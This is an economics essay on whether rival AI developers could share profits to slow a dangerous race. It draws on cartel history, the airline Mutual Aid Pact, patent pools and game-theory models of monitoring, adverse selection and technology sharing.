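The company is still tempted to under-report its sales, because each kilogram it hides saves it $1 in this example. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) worked out conditions under which companies in this kind of cartel will report their sales truthfully and make the payments, even though none of them can see another's prices or sales.

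Cartels also looked for figures that a member couldn't easily falsify. Hoffmann-La Roche, the largest maker of vitamin B2, used Japan's official export statistics to check on Takeda, the only cartel member producing there. Members of a European insulated-pipe cartel had their auditors certify their yearly sales and exchanged the certificates. Several other European cartels sent their figures to Fides, a Swiss company that combined them and sent back totals.

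These methods couldn't protect the cartels from outsiders or informers. The lysine cartel ended in 1995 after Mark Whitacre, an executive at the American member Archer Daniels Midland, cooperated with the FBI. The cartels in vitamins B1, B2 and B6 broke up mainly because of exports from China, whose share of the vitamin B6 market rose from 3% to 48% in two years. Cheating was also a problem, particularly in vitamin B2, but Levenstein and Suslow judged it less important than the Chinese exports.

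### Airlines: sharing the gains from a strike

The Mutual Aid Pact, which six American airlines signed in 1958, was closer to AI profit sharing than any of these cartels, because it moved money from companies that had gained business to one that had lost it. When a strike grounded one of the airlines, the others paid it the extra revenue they had earned from passengers who switched to them, minus the cost of carrying those passengers.

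Nobody could hide or fake a strike, so the member airlines knew at once when they owed money. They calculated the amount from the traffic figures and accounts they already had to report to their regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board. The Board had approved the pact, so an airline that refused to pay would have been breaking a public contract that the regulator knew about, and the airlines did not need a price war to enforce it.

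The pact lasted for twenty years, until Congress ended it in the law that deregulated the industry. It lasted partly because of regulators and partly because any member might face the next strike, so an airline that paid one year could expect to collect in another. A developer that wins the AI race, however, may not expect to need its rivals' money again.

The pact also changed how airlines behaved. Labor unions objected that an airline receiving money from its competitors could afford to hold out longer against its own workers. The other airlines could verify that a strike was happening, but it was much harder for them to tell whether the struck airline had tried hard enough to avoid or settle it. AI developers would have the same difficulty judging each other's safety efforts.

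### What AI developers could see

AI developers would have to watch several things, some much easier to observe than others. The times in the table are rough judgments.

| Promise | What could reveal a breach | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| To pay a share of revenue | Audited accounts, and payment records from customers and cloud providers | Within a quarter or a year |
| To limit total computing power | Chip purchases, new data centers and electricity use | Within months |
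| To hide no stronger models | Access for rivals or outside evaluators | Within days or weeks with access, otherwise at release |
| To maintain safety effort | Inspection of individual research projects | Perhaps never |

Revenue is the easiest thing to check. Pipe makers exchanged auditors' certificates while hiding from the police, and AI developers could exchange them openly. They would still have to agree on how to count free services, payments in shares and sales by subsidiaries.

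Total computing power is also hard to conceal. A large data center needs land, power lines and thousands of chips from a few suppliers, and records of these could serve the same purpose as Japan's export statistics did for Roche. But a developer could begin a secret sprint without buying new chips, by moving existing ones from safety research or customer service to training.

A developer can also use a powerful model internally for months before rivals learn what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh found that this kind of lag makes restraint harder to sustain. In 2026, a security incident at Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, involved a model that OpenAI was using only for internal research. Other developers' safety teams had not had a chance to test it.

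One proposal from 2026 would require a developer that starts using a model internally to give researchers at rival companies access to it. An inspector would only have to check that the rivals were getting the same model as the developer's own staff. The rivals would have good reason to check this themselves, since they would use the model in their own work. The rule would also make racing ahead in secret less useful, because a model that was good at AI research would speed up the rivals' research too.

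A developer could get around this rule by offering rivals a weakened version or charging them an absurdly high price. The rule could also speed up the race at first by helping companies that had fallen behind. Developers have strong commercial reasons to resist it. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models because OpenAI staff had been using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before releasing GPT-5.

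The AI Futures Project has suggested going further and publishing every new research method immediately as part of an international agreement. That would reveal more about research effort, but monitors would have to watch far more than a list of models. It would be less intrusive to let outside auditors see everything and tell the other signatories only whether a developer had kept its promises. Fides protected its clients' figures in much the same way. The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House Accord might eventually do this, if their contracts allowed them to report to competitors.

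How a developer divides its computing power between safety and capability is the hardest of these things to check. Its records may show which team ran a job, how many chips the job used and for how long, but not what the team learned from it. Many experiments also serve both purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Suppose a developer has relabeled some capability research as safety research, and an auditor examines 50 random jobs from the safety budget. If 10% of the jobs are mislabeled and the auditor can always tell, the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. If the auditor recognizes only one in four mislabeled jobs, the chance is 72%. If only 2% of the jobs are mislabeled, the chances fall to 64% and 22%, respectively. Examining more jobs would help, but only if the auditor could prove the mislabeling to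 developers with an interest in disputing it.

The railroads got new figures every week and the citric acid producers every month, while AI developers would have only a few major releases a year to go by. Makers of electrical equipment had a similar problem when they rigged bids in the 1950s. They could use a simple formula to take turns winning orders for switchgear, which customers bought often and in small amounts. But a single order for turbine generators could make up a year's sales, so no formula worked and the companies had to stay in regular contact.

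### Which kinds of cheating the signatories could police

Developers could adapt the vitamin makers' buy-back to computing power. Each would have a quota for capability research, and a developer that exceeded its quota would have to give its rivals computing power equal to the excess for safety research. This would work for small overruns, deliberate or not, as long as auditors could measure them.

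The buy-back would be less effective against a sprint for the prize, like the one in the earlier example that was worth $10 billion to a developer when the prize wasn't shared. If that sprint used $2 billion of computing power meant for safety, handing over the same amount to rivals would not deter it. If more than 80% of the prize were pooled, the sprint would be worth less than $2 billion and the buy-back would deter it. This assumes that auditors are certain to discover the sprint, that the developer still has to settle its account afterward, and that whoever wins the prize pays.

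Developers could therefore police the underreporting of revenue better than any other kind of cheating. Cartels checked sales for years with fewer legal tools than AI developers would have, and the airlines did it with a regulator's help. Developers could probably also detect a large increase in total computing power. Opening their internal models to one another or to evaluators could make a big lead much harder to hide.

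The railroads, refiners, vitamin makers and airlines could all settle their accounts in tons, dollars or passengers, and none of them had to measure how carefully a rival was working. Detecting a quiet cut in safety effort would require that measurement. Until auditors can make it reliably, a profit-sharing agreement could not count on catching secret racing and would have to rely on making it less profitable.

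The penalties in these cases worked on companies that expected to do business with one another again the following year, so they would do less to prevent an open refusal to pay. A hearing or a buy-back would work only if the winner chose to take part.

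## Agreeing on shares when each developer knows only its own strength

The developers would have to agree on how to divide the money before anyone could ask a winner to pay. Each knows much more about its own unreleased models than about its rivals'. A developer that knows it is ahead will want a larger share or no agreement, so an offer of equal shares appeals most to those that expect to lose. Economists call this adverse selection. Health insurers face it when the people most eager to buy a policy already know they are ill.

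### Who accepts equal shares

Suppose two developers compete for a $100 billion prize. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. A strong developer beats a weak one 90% of the time, and two of equal strength each win half the time. A strong developer therefore puts its chance of winning at 70%, the average of 90% and 50%. A weak one puts its chance at 30%.

If AI were harmless, pooling the whole prize would give each developer $50 billion. On average, the weak one would gain $20 billion and the strong one would lose $20 billion, so the strong one would refuse. But a disaster would destroy the prize, and the agreement makes a disaster less likely. If signing cuts the chance of disaster to 10%, it is worth $45 billion to each developer. Racing is worth $70 billion times the chance of a safe race to the strong developer, so it will sign only if a race would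 carry at least a 36% chance of disaster. The weak developer will sign whatever the risk of a race.

The strong developer is easier to persuade if the agreement pools less of the prize:

| Pooled fraction | Winner ends with ($ billion) | Loser gets ($ billion) | Strong developer's average ($ billion, if no disaster) | Race risk at which it signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 65 | 16% |
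| 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 60 | 23% |
| 0.75 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 55 | 29% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 36% |

The last column assumes that every version of the agreement cuts the risk to 10%, but a version that pooled less would probably reduce the risk by less.

These thresholds also depend on a strong developer expecting any rival to sign. If it expects other strong developers to refuse, its signature matters only when its rival is weak, and it would beat a weak rival nine times out of ten. It will then join a full pool only if the race risk is at least 50%. At risks between 36% and 50%, a strong developer signs if and only if it expects other strong developers to sign.

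Giving strong developers a larger share would help if others could tell which developers were strong. If a developer could get 60% of the pool by claiming to be strong, a weak one would make the same claim. Partial pooling avoids this problem because the outcome of the race determines who receives more. With half the prize pooled, a strong developer expects $60 billion and a weak one $40 billion, and neither has to prove its strength beforehand. However, half the incentive to race remains.

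### What a refusal reveals

A company that refuses to join also gives its rivals a clue about its strength. Cramton and Palfrey (1990), in *Ratifiable Mechanisms*, analyzed this effect in a cartel of two firms. Each firm's production cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and is known only to that firm. Under the proposed cartel, both firms announce their costs, the one with the lower cost produces as a monopolist, and they divide the revenue so that neither gains by lying. If either refuses to join, they compete by choosing how much to produce.

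If a refusal revealed nothing, every firm would do better in the cartel. Even a firm with a cost of 0.22, which fares worst in the cartel, expects a profit of 0.0999 from joining and 0.093 from competing. But efficient firms gain the least by joining, so a firm whose rival refuses will infer that the rival is efficient. It will cut its own output because it expects the rival to produce a lot, and this leaves more of the market to the rival. Refusing is then more profitable for any firm with a cost below 0.444. Firms with higher costs still prefer the cartel, so the inference that a refusing firm is efficient is correct. The chance that at least one of the two firms has a cost below 0.444 is 69%.

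A leading AI developer might similarly benefit from refusing to sign. Investors and researchers could take the refusal as a sign of confidence and move to that developer, while weaker rivals might give up. If a weak rival always dropped out after a refusal in the earlier example, a strong developer's chance of winning would rise from 70% to 75%. The strong developer would then join a full pool only at a race risk of 40% or more. The race would probably also be safer with one developer gone, which would make the strong developer even less inclined to sign. Bova and colleagues left private information out of their analysis of windfall clauses because, they noted, a pledge would signal the company's hidden capability.

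An agreement's terms determine whether refusing it suggests strength or weakness. In another of Cramton and Palfrey's examples, any firm that produces at all must produce at least a small minimum amount. Only firms with high costs dislike this rule. A firm that objected would reveal that it was weak, its rival would produce more, and the objector would end up worse off than if it had accepted. A minimum level of safety spending might work the same way for AI developers, since a company that objected would look short of money.

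Larger groups have more trouble if everyone must agree. Cramton and Palfrey (1990), in *Cartel Enforcement with Uncertainty About Costs*, found that when each firm knows only its own cost, large cartels can't achieve the monopoly outcome if approval must be unanimous, but can if fewer approvals are enough. In the AI example, a group of five developers would have a 97% chance of including at least one strong one. Private companies can't force a rival to share its profits by outvoting it, but a law could bind all of them once most had agreed.

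Cramton and Palfrey also considered firms that are unsure about a cost they all have in common. Perfect collusion is then possible in large cartels under any voting rule. By analogy, AI developers could still agree if none of them knew how large the prize would be or how hard advanced AI would be to build, but what each knows about its own position makes agreement difficult.

Gandal and Scotchmer (1993), in *Coordinating Research Through Research Joint Ventures*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They show that a venture can get its members to invest the amounts that maximize their joint profit, even though each member knows only how good its own researchers are. Every member joins willingly, and the payments between members add up to zero. This works because the payments can depend on evidence of ability that appears later. Partial pooling is a crude version of the same idea, in which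 the evidence is who wins the race.

If the members can't observe one another's investment either, the venture can no longer get the right investment using payments that add up to zero and leave every member willing to join. Gandal and Scotchmer give a condition under which it could still do so if money could enter or leave the group. Allowing such transfers is similar to Holmstrom's remedy for free riding. AI developers are closer to this harder case, because they can't easily see how much real safety work a rival is doing.

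### Signing before anyone knows who is ahead

If the two developers in the example signed before learning whether they were strong or weak, each would put its chance of winning at 50%. Racing would then be worth $50 billion times the chance of a safe outcome. Both would join a full pool if it reduced the risk at all, so the threshold for race risk would fall from 36% to 10%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case for early collaboration in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online discussion of the book, he thought people should start collaborating while they don't know who will benefit more, but that this is hard because few of them yet see the project as important. A suitable first step might be to promote a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely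 shared ethical ideals. This principle is much easier to accept than a schedule of payments because it is much vaguer.

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* also argues that such deals must be made early or not at all, but warns that early deals let people commit to enormously important terms before they are wise enough to judge them. The list of members can also go out of date. An agreement among the leading developers of 2020 would have left out Anthropic, founded in 2021, and xAI, founded in 2023.

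Today's developers can't go back to complete ignorance, but they could agree to share only profits from several years ahead. A lead in this year's models may not matter much by then. If a strong developer thought its present lead gave it only a 55% chance of winning the later prize, it would join a full pool at a race risk of 18%. But the agreement would do little to stop developers racing for earlier profits, and it might start too late if the decisive period came sooner than expected.

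### Whether revealing capability would help

Developers could instead show one another, or an auditor, how capable their systems are, and base shares on that evidence rather than on claims. But what they learned would also change how they raced. With two developers, even a confidential audit would not prevent this, because a 60% share would reveal who was ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which every team knows everyone's. The race is always safest when no team knows any capability. In 2013 they thought this case was close to the real situation, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

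A company that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the danger is greatest when every company happens to be weak. If companies know everyone's capabilities, they take risks when the top two are close. The table adds private knowledge and a larger pool to the earlier results for two companies, using the same assumptions.

| Pooled fraction | Nobody knows any capability | Each company knows its own | Everybody knows every capability |
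|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 60% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 44% | 17% |

Sharing reduces the chance of disaster much less when each company knows only its own strength. As companies become more careful, their scores in the race bunch together, so a small cut in safety would move a company ahead of more of its possible rivals. This offsets much of the benefit of a smaller prize. By contrast, a company that knows its rival's strength can tell whether a cut would put it ahead.

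Openness therefore helps developers that share profits more than those that don't. If skill counts for twice as much, revealing capability raises the risk from 33% to 42% without sharing and from 23% to 30% with half the prize pooled. With 90% pooled, it lowers the risk from 12% to 9%. A small profit-sharing agreement could thus be more dangerous with full disclosure than with secrecy.

In these calculations, the company with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models a race between two states. "Decisiveness" is how much a lead matters in their model. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that raises its score by cutting safety from 0.8 to 0.7 increases its chance of winning from 50% to 65%. At a decisiveness of 1, the same cut increases it only to about 52%.

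More decisive races are generally more dangerous, since a small cut in safety gains more. Revealing capabilities then makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety to win if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case in which rivals dislike losing almost as much as a disaster. In that case, openness is safer than private knowledge up to a decisiveness of 6 and more dangerous above it. As luck matters more, closely matched rivals that know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, because cutting safety no longer gains them much.

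Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of an unverified claim with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved a small lead, and the United States revived its own delayed program and launched a satellite four months later. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and Cold War rivalry had many other causes.

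The history of the atomic bomb suggests that decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it was spending far more money on building one. If AI follows the same pattern, developers would do better to reveal their capabilities early. Revealing them later, when each developer can tell what it would take to win, could make close rivals race harder.

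Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each side then gets less of the benefit of its own care. Under their formula, if both sides' precautions matter equally and neither side knows its own capability, a winner-take-all race reduces each side's safety by up to half. Pooling half the prize would limit that reduction to at most a third.

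### Paying a laggard or sharing technology with it

Even if everyone can see who is ahead, a leader and a laggard may not be able to agree on a payment. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states that build up knowledge of AI over time. At some unknown point, a further discovery gives one of them transformative AI, which brings it a lasting benefit and harms the other. Research also causes accidents that harm both.

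The leader could pay the laggard to stop doing research. But as the leader pulls further ahead, the laggard becomes less of a threat, so the leader is willing to pay less. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it wouldn't race even without the money, and the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it will start racing again while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too and will stop paying earlier, and by the same reasoning the arrangement may never start. A single large upfront payment doesn't help, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

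This unraveling happens when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off, because the laggard can then predict when the payments will end. When discoveries are slow, a laggard can expect payments to last long enough to make stopping research worthwhile.

Sharing technology can work when payments fail. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, and the laggard does no research of its own. The gap stays the same, so the laggard can still threaten to race if the leader stops sharing. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for the research, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents.

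The leader and the laggard cooperate only if the gap between them is the right size, at least when ordinary advances in AI are valuable enough to keep a distant laggard in the race. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers not to share. This gives companies another reason to misstate their strength. A laggard three discoveries behind would want to look closer, and a leader would want to look no more than two ahead.

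Raising the stakes can make this bargain easier, because it gives the leader more reason to avoid a race it might lose. In the same example, when Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing to a quarter of its original level for either side, the leader refuses to share technology whatever the gap. Profit sharing also reduces the stakes of winning, so it could sometimes undermine a technology-sharing agreement that would otherwise hold.

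Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. Stafford and Trager find that technology sharing can survive even if the laggard can do research in secret, provided that accidents are likely or harmful enough, or that transformative AI is far enough away. It can also survive if the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, with the leader handing over one piece of knowledge at a time on a fixed schedule. But an unlucky leader may then have nothing left to share, and the agreement will collapse even though nobody cheated.

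Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons objected to a draft that only banned them from getting any, and the treaty won approval after the United States and the Soviet Union added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But alliances also discouraged states from building weapons, and some studies find that civilian nuclear help made recipients more likely to seek them. AI companies might face the same problem, since a technique shared to improve an ordinary product could also help a laggard build a dangerous system.

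Most payments under a profit-sharing agreement would come after the race, when threatening to resume racing would no longer give a laggard much leverage. Regular access to the leader's models or methods would give the laggard something of value earlier. The previous section's proposal to give rival researchers access to a developer's internal models would do this.

### Dye makers and fixed shares

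In 1904 the German synthetic dye makers BASF, Bayer and Agfa agreed to pool their profits and divide them in fixed proportions, with 43% each for BASF and Bayer and 14% for the much smaller Agfa. Two of their main competitors, Hoechst and Cassella, formed their own alliance that year by exchanging shares. In 1916 both groups joined a wider pool with other German dye makers. The companies kept their own factories and sales organizations until 1925, when they merged to form IG Farben.

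The Swiss companies Ciba, Geigy and Sandoz set up a profit pool in Basel in 1918. Ciba, the largest, received about half of the pooled profits. The pool lasted until the early 1950s, and the three companies then operated separately until Ciba and Geigy merged in 1970.

The dye makers divided profits unequally and kept doing so through wars and large changes in their markets. But they had been selling dyes for years, so each knew roughly how big the others were. They also sold hundreds of products, and none expected a single discovery to put the others out of business. Although their pools are good evidence that rivals can accept fixed shares once they know each other's strengths, they are weak evidence about rivals whose best products are still secret.

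AI developers could copy the German pools by basing shares on current revenue. That formula would please a company with large sales and an ordinary next model, but not a smaller company with a much better unreleased model, whose participation might matter most. The German pools may also have lasted because they led toward a merger, which would be a more drastic change for AI developers than an annual payment.

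### Revenue or profit

Once the race is over, each developer would still know more about its own accounts than the others do. Suppose four developers pool half their profits and split the pool equally. For each dollar of profit a developer reports, it pays in 50 cents and gets 12.5 cents back, so it loses 37.5 cents. A developer would therefore save $3.75 billion by moving $10 billion of costs into the business whose profits it shares.

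A company with several businesses has many ways to do this. Google could charge its AI division more for computing power, or count income from an AI assistant as income from search or office software. A developer that sells only AI has fewer places to move its costs, but it could spend its profits on training the next model and report almost no profit for years. The spending would be real and would also help the company stay ahead.

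Chan and Zhang (2012) show in *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* that a cartel may be able to enforce an agreement even if it sees none of its members' prices, sales or costs. So profit sharing may be possible in theory even when companies keep their accounts secret. Companies that sign an agreement openly would still prefer figures that an auditor can check.

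Sharing revenue avoids most disputes over costs, but it can discourage useful sales. Suppose a developer can sell a service for $100 that costs $95 to provide. If four developers pool half their profits, the seller keeps $3.13 of the $5 profit. If they instead pool 10% of their revenue, the seller pays in $10 and gets $2.50 back, so it loses $2.50 on the sale. It would have to raise the price or turn the customer away. A revenue share also doesn't account for safety spending, which makes free riding worse, and it doesn't settle how much of a search engine's or phone's revenue comes from AI.

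The Iowa Pool's fixed allowance for costs was a compromise between sharing revenue and sharing profit. The railroads didn't have to inspect one another's expenses, and a railroad that cut its costs kept all the savings. AI developers could set a similar allowance and add audited safety spending to it. This would suit companies with similar costs, but Google designs many of its own chips while other developers rent much of their computing power. An allowance large enough to cover the costs of the highest-cost company would let the lowest-cost company keep much of its profit out of the pool.

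## Who joins and who stays out: the record of patent pools

Once the developers have a formula for dividing the money, each must still decide whether to sign. If the agreement slows its members down, a developer that stays out gets slower rivals and a safer race without giving up any profit. Patent owners have faced a similar choice since the 1850s. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together and divide the royalties, but an owner that refuses to join can sometimes earn more than the members do.

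### When staying out pays

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, asked when a cartel that covers part of an industry will keep the same members. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. Members hold back their output to raise the price, while outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. If all the firms have the same costs, outsiders therefore always earn more than members.

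This doesn't mean that every member should leave, because each departure weakens the cartel and lowers the price for everyone. The table applies formulas from one of d'Aspremont and colleagues' examples to an industry of five firms, with profit in arbitrary units.

| Firms in the cartel | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 125 |
| 1 | 126 | 128 |
| 2 | 130 | 136 |
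| 3 | 137 | 151 |
| 4 | 149 | 177 |
| 5 | 167 | – |

Only a cartel of three of the five firms is stable. A member earns 137 and would earn 136 if it left, while an outsider earns 151 and would earn 149 if it joined. All five firms would prefer a full cartel to this one, but a full cartel would break up because each firm would earn 177 as the only outsider.

d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that at least one stable cartel always exists among a finite number of identical firms. It may be too small to matter, though. In their example, three is the only stable size however many firms there are beyond three, so an industry of 30 would have a cartel of three. They quote a remark that Stigler made about mergers in 1950, that a promoter can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

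One remedy is an agreement that takes effect only if everyone signs, as Bova and colleagues assumed for their windfall clause. A firm that refuses then earns 125 instead of 177, so all five should sign. But this works only if the other four would abandon the cartel when one firm refuses. They would earn 149 each by going ahead without that firm and 125 by abandoning the cartel, so a firm that expects them to go ahead will still refuse.

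An AI race can have the same structure. Suppose five equal developers compete for a $100 billion prize, and a race carries a 50% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. Each developer then expects $10 billion. If all five sign an agreement that cuts the risk to 10%, each expects $18 billion. Suppose instead that one stays out and the risk is 20%. The outsider's chance of winning rises from 20% to 30% because the others have slowed down, so it expects $24 billion, while each signatory expects $14 billion. The signatories are still better off than in a full race, so they have no reason to abandon the agreement because one developer stayed out.

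The outsider would join if staying out gave it less than a 22.5% chance of winning, or if its own racing kept the risk of disaster above 40%. Agreements that include everyone are therefore easiest to reach when a single developer can't improve its chance of winning much by staying out, or when one racing developer is nearly as dangerous as five.

### Why owners pool their patents

Patent pools have an advantage over cartels because their members often need one another. Suppose two companies own the patents used in a video player, and manufacturers can't sell it without a licence from both. If the royalties add up to $*P* a player, manufacturers sell 100 − *P* thousand players a year. Owners who set their royalties separately will each charge about $33 a player and earn about $1.11 million a year. If they license the patents together, they will charge a total of $50 a player instead of about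 $67, and each will earn $1.25 million a year because manufacturers will sell more players.

This happens because raising one owner's royalty also reduces the other owner's sales, and an owner acting alone ignores that loss. Lerner and Tirole (2003), in *Efficient Patent Pools*, show that the result holds more generally, as long as a higher royalty would make customers give up the technology rather than just drop one patent from it. Such patents are complements, meaning each is worth more with the other.

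The result is reversed for substitute patents, which do the same job. If either of two patents is enough to make the player, competition between the owners drives the royalty down towards zero, and a pool would raise it to $50. Most patents fall between these extremes. Lerner and Tirole point out that the same patents can be complements when royalties are low, because users want all of them, and substitutes when royalties are high, because users look for ones they can do without.

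Lerner and Tirole also found that good pools can be told from bad ones by letting every member license its own patents outside the pool. If the patents are substitutes, a member would offer its own for slightly less than the pool's price and take all the customers, so the pool would lose its power over prices. If they are complements, the pool would be unaffected, because a separate licence is of little use to a manufacturer that still needs the other patents. Of 63 pools in an earlier sample that Lerner and Tirole cite, 44% allowed such licences.

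Even owners of complementary patents may prefer to stay out of a pool. The table extends the video player example to more owners and gives yearly earnings in millions of dollars. It assumes that the pool and any outsider set their royalties at the same time.

| Owners of needed patents | Each owner, no pool | Each owner, full pool | A lone outsider | Each member, if one stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
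| 2 | 1.11 | 1.25 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 1.11 | 0.22 |

With three owners, one that stayed out would earn more than in the full pool, but only if the other two kept pooling. Those two would do better to stop, since they would earn 0.56 each if they pooled and 0.63 each without a pool. The third owner can foresee this, so it has good reason to join. If one of six owners stays out, the other five do slightly better by staying together, so each owner would like to be the one outside.

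Mattioli (2018), in *Patent Pool Outsiders*, describes a 2005 model by the economists Reiko Aoki and Sadao Nagaoka in which, similarly, a pool can include every owner of essential patents only if there are few of them. His interviews with lawyers and executives led him to think that theorists had exaggerated the power of outsiders, the owners who don't join. A pool publishes its rates, so manufacturers can estimate what an outsider's patents are worth, and an American appeals court has accepted a pool's rates as evidence of a reasonable royalty.

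### Which firms join

In modern pools, an administrator collects royalties from manufacturers and pays the patent owners, so no member has to hand over money it already holds. The pools usually divide royalties by a simple rule, such as an equal amount for each patent or for each member. This avoids a lot of bargaining but suits some firms better than others. In a pool of 100 patents that pays the same amount for each, a firm with one crucial patent gets 1% of the royalties, while a firm with 30 minor ones gets 30%.

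Layne-Farrar and Lerner (2011) studied who accepts these terms in *To join or not to join*. Firms whose contributions were of similar value were more likely to agree to divide royalties by counting patents. Firms that both owned patents and made products were more likely to join a pool, probably because they also pay royalties and so benefit when the total is low. Qualcomm, which earned most of its money from licensing, was openly reluctant to join a pool for 3G mobile phone patents.

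Mattioli reports that Layne-Farrar and Lerner estimated that most pools contained about a third of the eligible firms. The pools held between about 10% and 89% of the patents that a manufacturer might need. Some of the missing patents may not have been essential, since firms decide for themselves which patents to declare essential. But firms were less likely to join pools whose rules would underpay them, which suggests that many stayed out deliberately.

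A dispute over terms can divide patent owners even when they need one another's patents, as happened with HEVC, a standard for compressing high-resolution video. By 2015 the administrator MPEG LA was licensing the HEVC patents of 27 owners. General Electric, Technicolor, Dolby, Philips and Mitsubishi Electric backed a competing pool, HEVC Advance, and video companies complained that they could no longer tell what the technology would cost. In the video player example, dividing the patents between two pools would raise the total royalty from $50 to $67 and reduce the owners' combined earnings by 11%.

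Simple rules also make it expensive to win over a reluctant owner. Suppose ten members of an equal-shares pool each receive $1 million a year, and an outsider earns $2 million on its own. To match that, the pool would have to pay all 11 members $2 million each, and manufacturers would pay $22 million instead of the current $12 million. Mattioli concludes that manufacturers are sometimes better off with an incomplete pool. AI developers would find it even harder to attract a strong outsider, because they can't increase the prize to raise everyone's share. They would have to give the newcomer more than the others or pool less of their profits.

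### What pools did to invention

The first American pool, the Sewing Machine Combination, lasted from 1856 to 1877. Lampe and Moser (2009), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, found that invention slowed as soon as the pool formed and recovered only after it dissolved. They measured invention by counting patents and by how many stitches a minute the machines could sew. The pool made it cheaper to license the nine patents needed for an up-to-date machine. But members paid less than outsiders and had less to fear from lawsuits, and new firms turned to inferior designs that the pool's patents didn't cover.

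The aircraft pool of 1917 formed after a government committee under Franklin D. Roosevelt urged the Wright brothers and their competitor Glenn Curtiss to pool patents that were blocking the production of planes. A later paper, also called *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, reports that American production rose from 83 planes in 1916 to 11,950 in 1918. The United States entered the First World War in 1917, so military orders would have greatly increased production even without the pool. The economist Floyd Vaughan thought that the pool had discouraged basic inventions, because every member could use whatever the others invented.

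The most systematic evidence comes from 20 industries in the 1930s, when the US government tolerated pools in the hope of ending the Depression. In *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*, Lampe and Moser (2013) used 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948 to compare narrow technology categories that contained pooled patents with closely related ones that didn't. The two groups followed similar trends before the pools formed. Afterward, each additional pooled patent in a category reduced new applications there by about 14%, or by 11% when Lampe and Moser gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often.

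The effect depended on whether the pool had joined competitors. Patent applications fell by 56% in categories where the pool combined patents from more than one member, but didn't fall significantly where one firm owned all the pooled patents. This fits the distinction between complements and substitutes, since firms with patents in the same narrow category had probably been competing to improve the same thing.

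These pools may have been worse than average. Most of the patent lists came from the records of government antitrust cases, so pools that never faced a lawsuit are probably missing. Some members had also agreed to stay out of one another's territory, as the American firm Bendix and four European makers of aircraft instruments did. Studies of other pools have had mixed results, with signs of more invention in compact discs and less in optical disk drives.

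The fall in invention was mainly among firms outside the pools, which produced about 97% of the patents. It was just as large when Lampe and Moser left out the members' own patents. One cause was the threat of lawsuits. Two makers of furniture slipcovers sued a competitor nine days after forming their pool, and had sued four competitors by 1941. Supporters of profit sharing might welcome a similar decline, since they want to slow AI research, but AI developers that shared only their profits would gain no such power to hold back outsiders.

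The pool between Technicolor and Eastman Kodak is a better example of members slowing each other down. In the early 1930s, Technicolor dominated colour film with a bulky camera that ran three strips of film at once. Both companies were working separately on a cheaper method that needed only one strip and an ordinary camera. After they pooled their patents in 1934 and Kodak promised not to process the new kind of film commercially in the wide format the industry used, research slowed.

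The government sued in 1947. Kodak spent $15 million on improving colour film between 1921 and 1948, including more than $3 million in 1948 alone. It introduced a successful single-strip film in 1950, the year a court order finished opening the two companies' patents to others. The share of American films made in colour rose from 20% that year to 58% in 1954. The pool had halted a research race between two close rivals for more than a decade, as a profit-sharing agreement is supposed to do. However, the companies had also promised to restrict what they sold, and no outsider had a comparable technology.

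### Whether AI developers need one another

A manufacturer needs a license for every essential video patent, but a company that has bought access to one leading AI model has much less need for a second, because the models can do mostly the same work. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55, against 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for the best models from OpenAI and Google.

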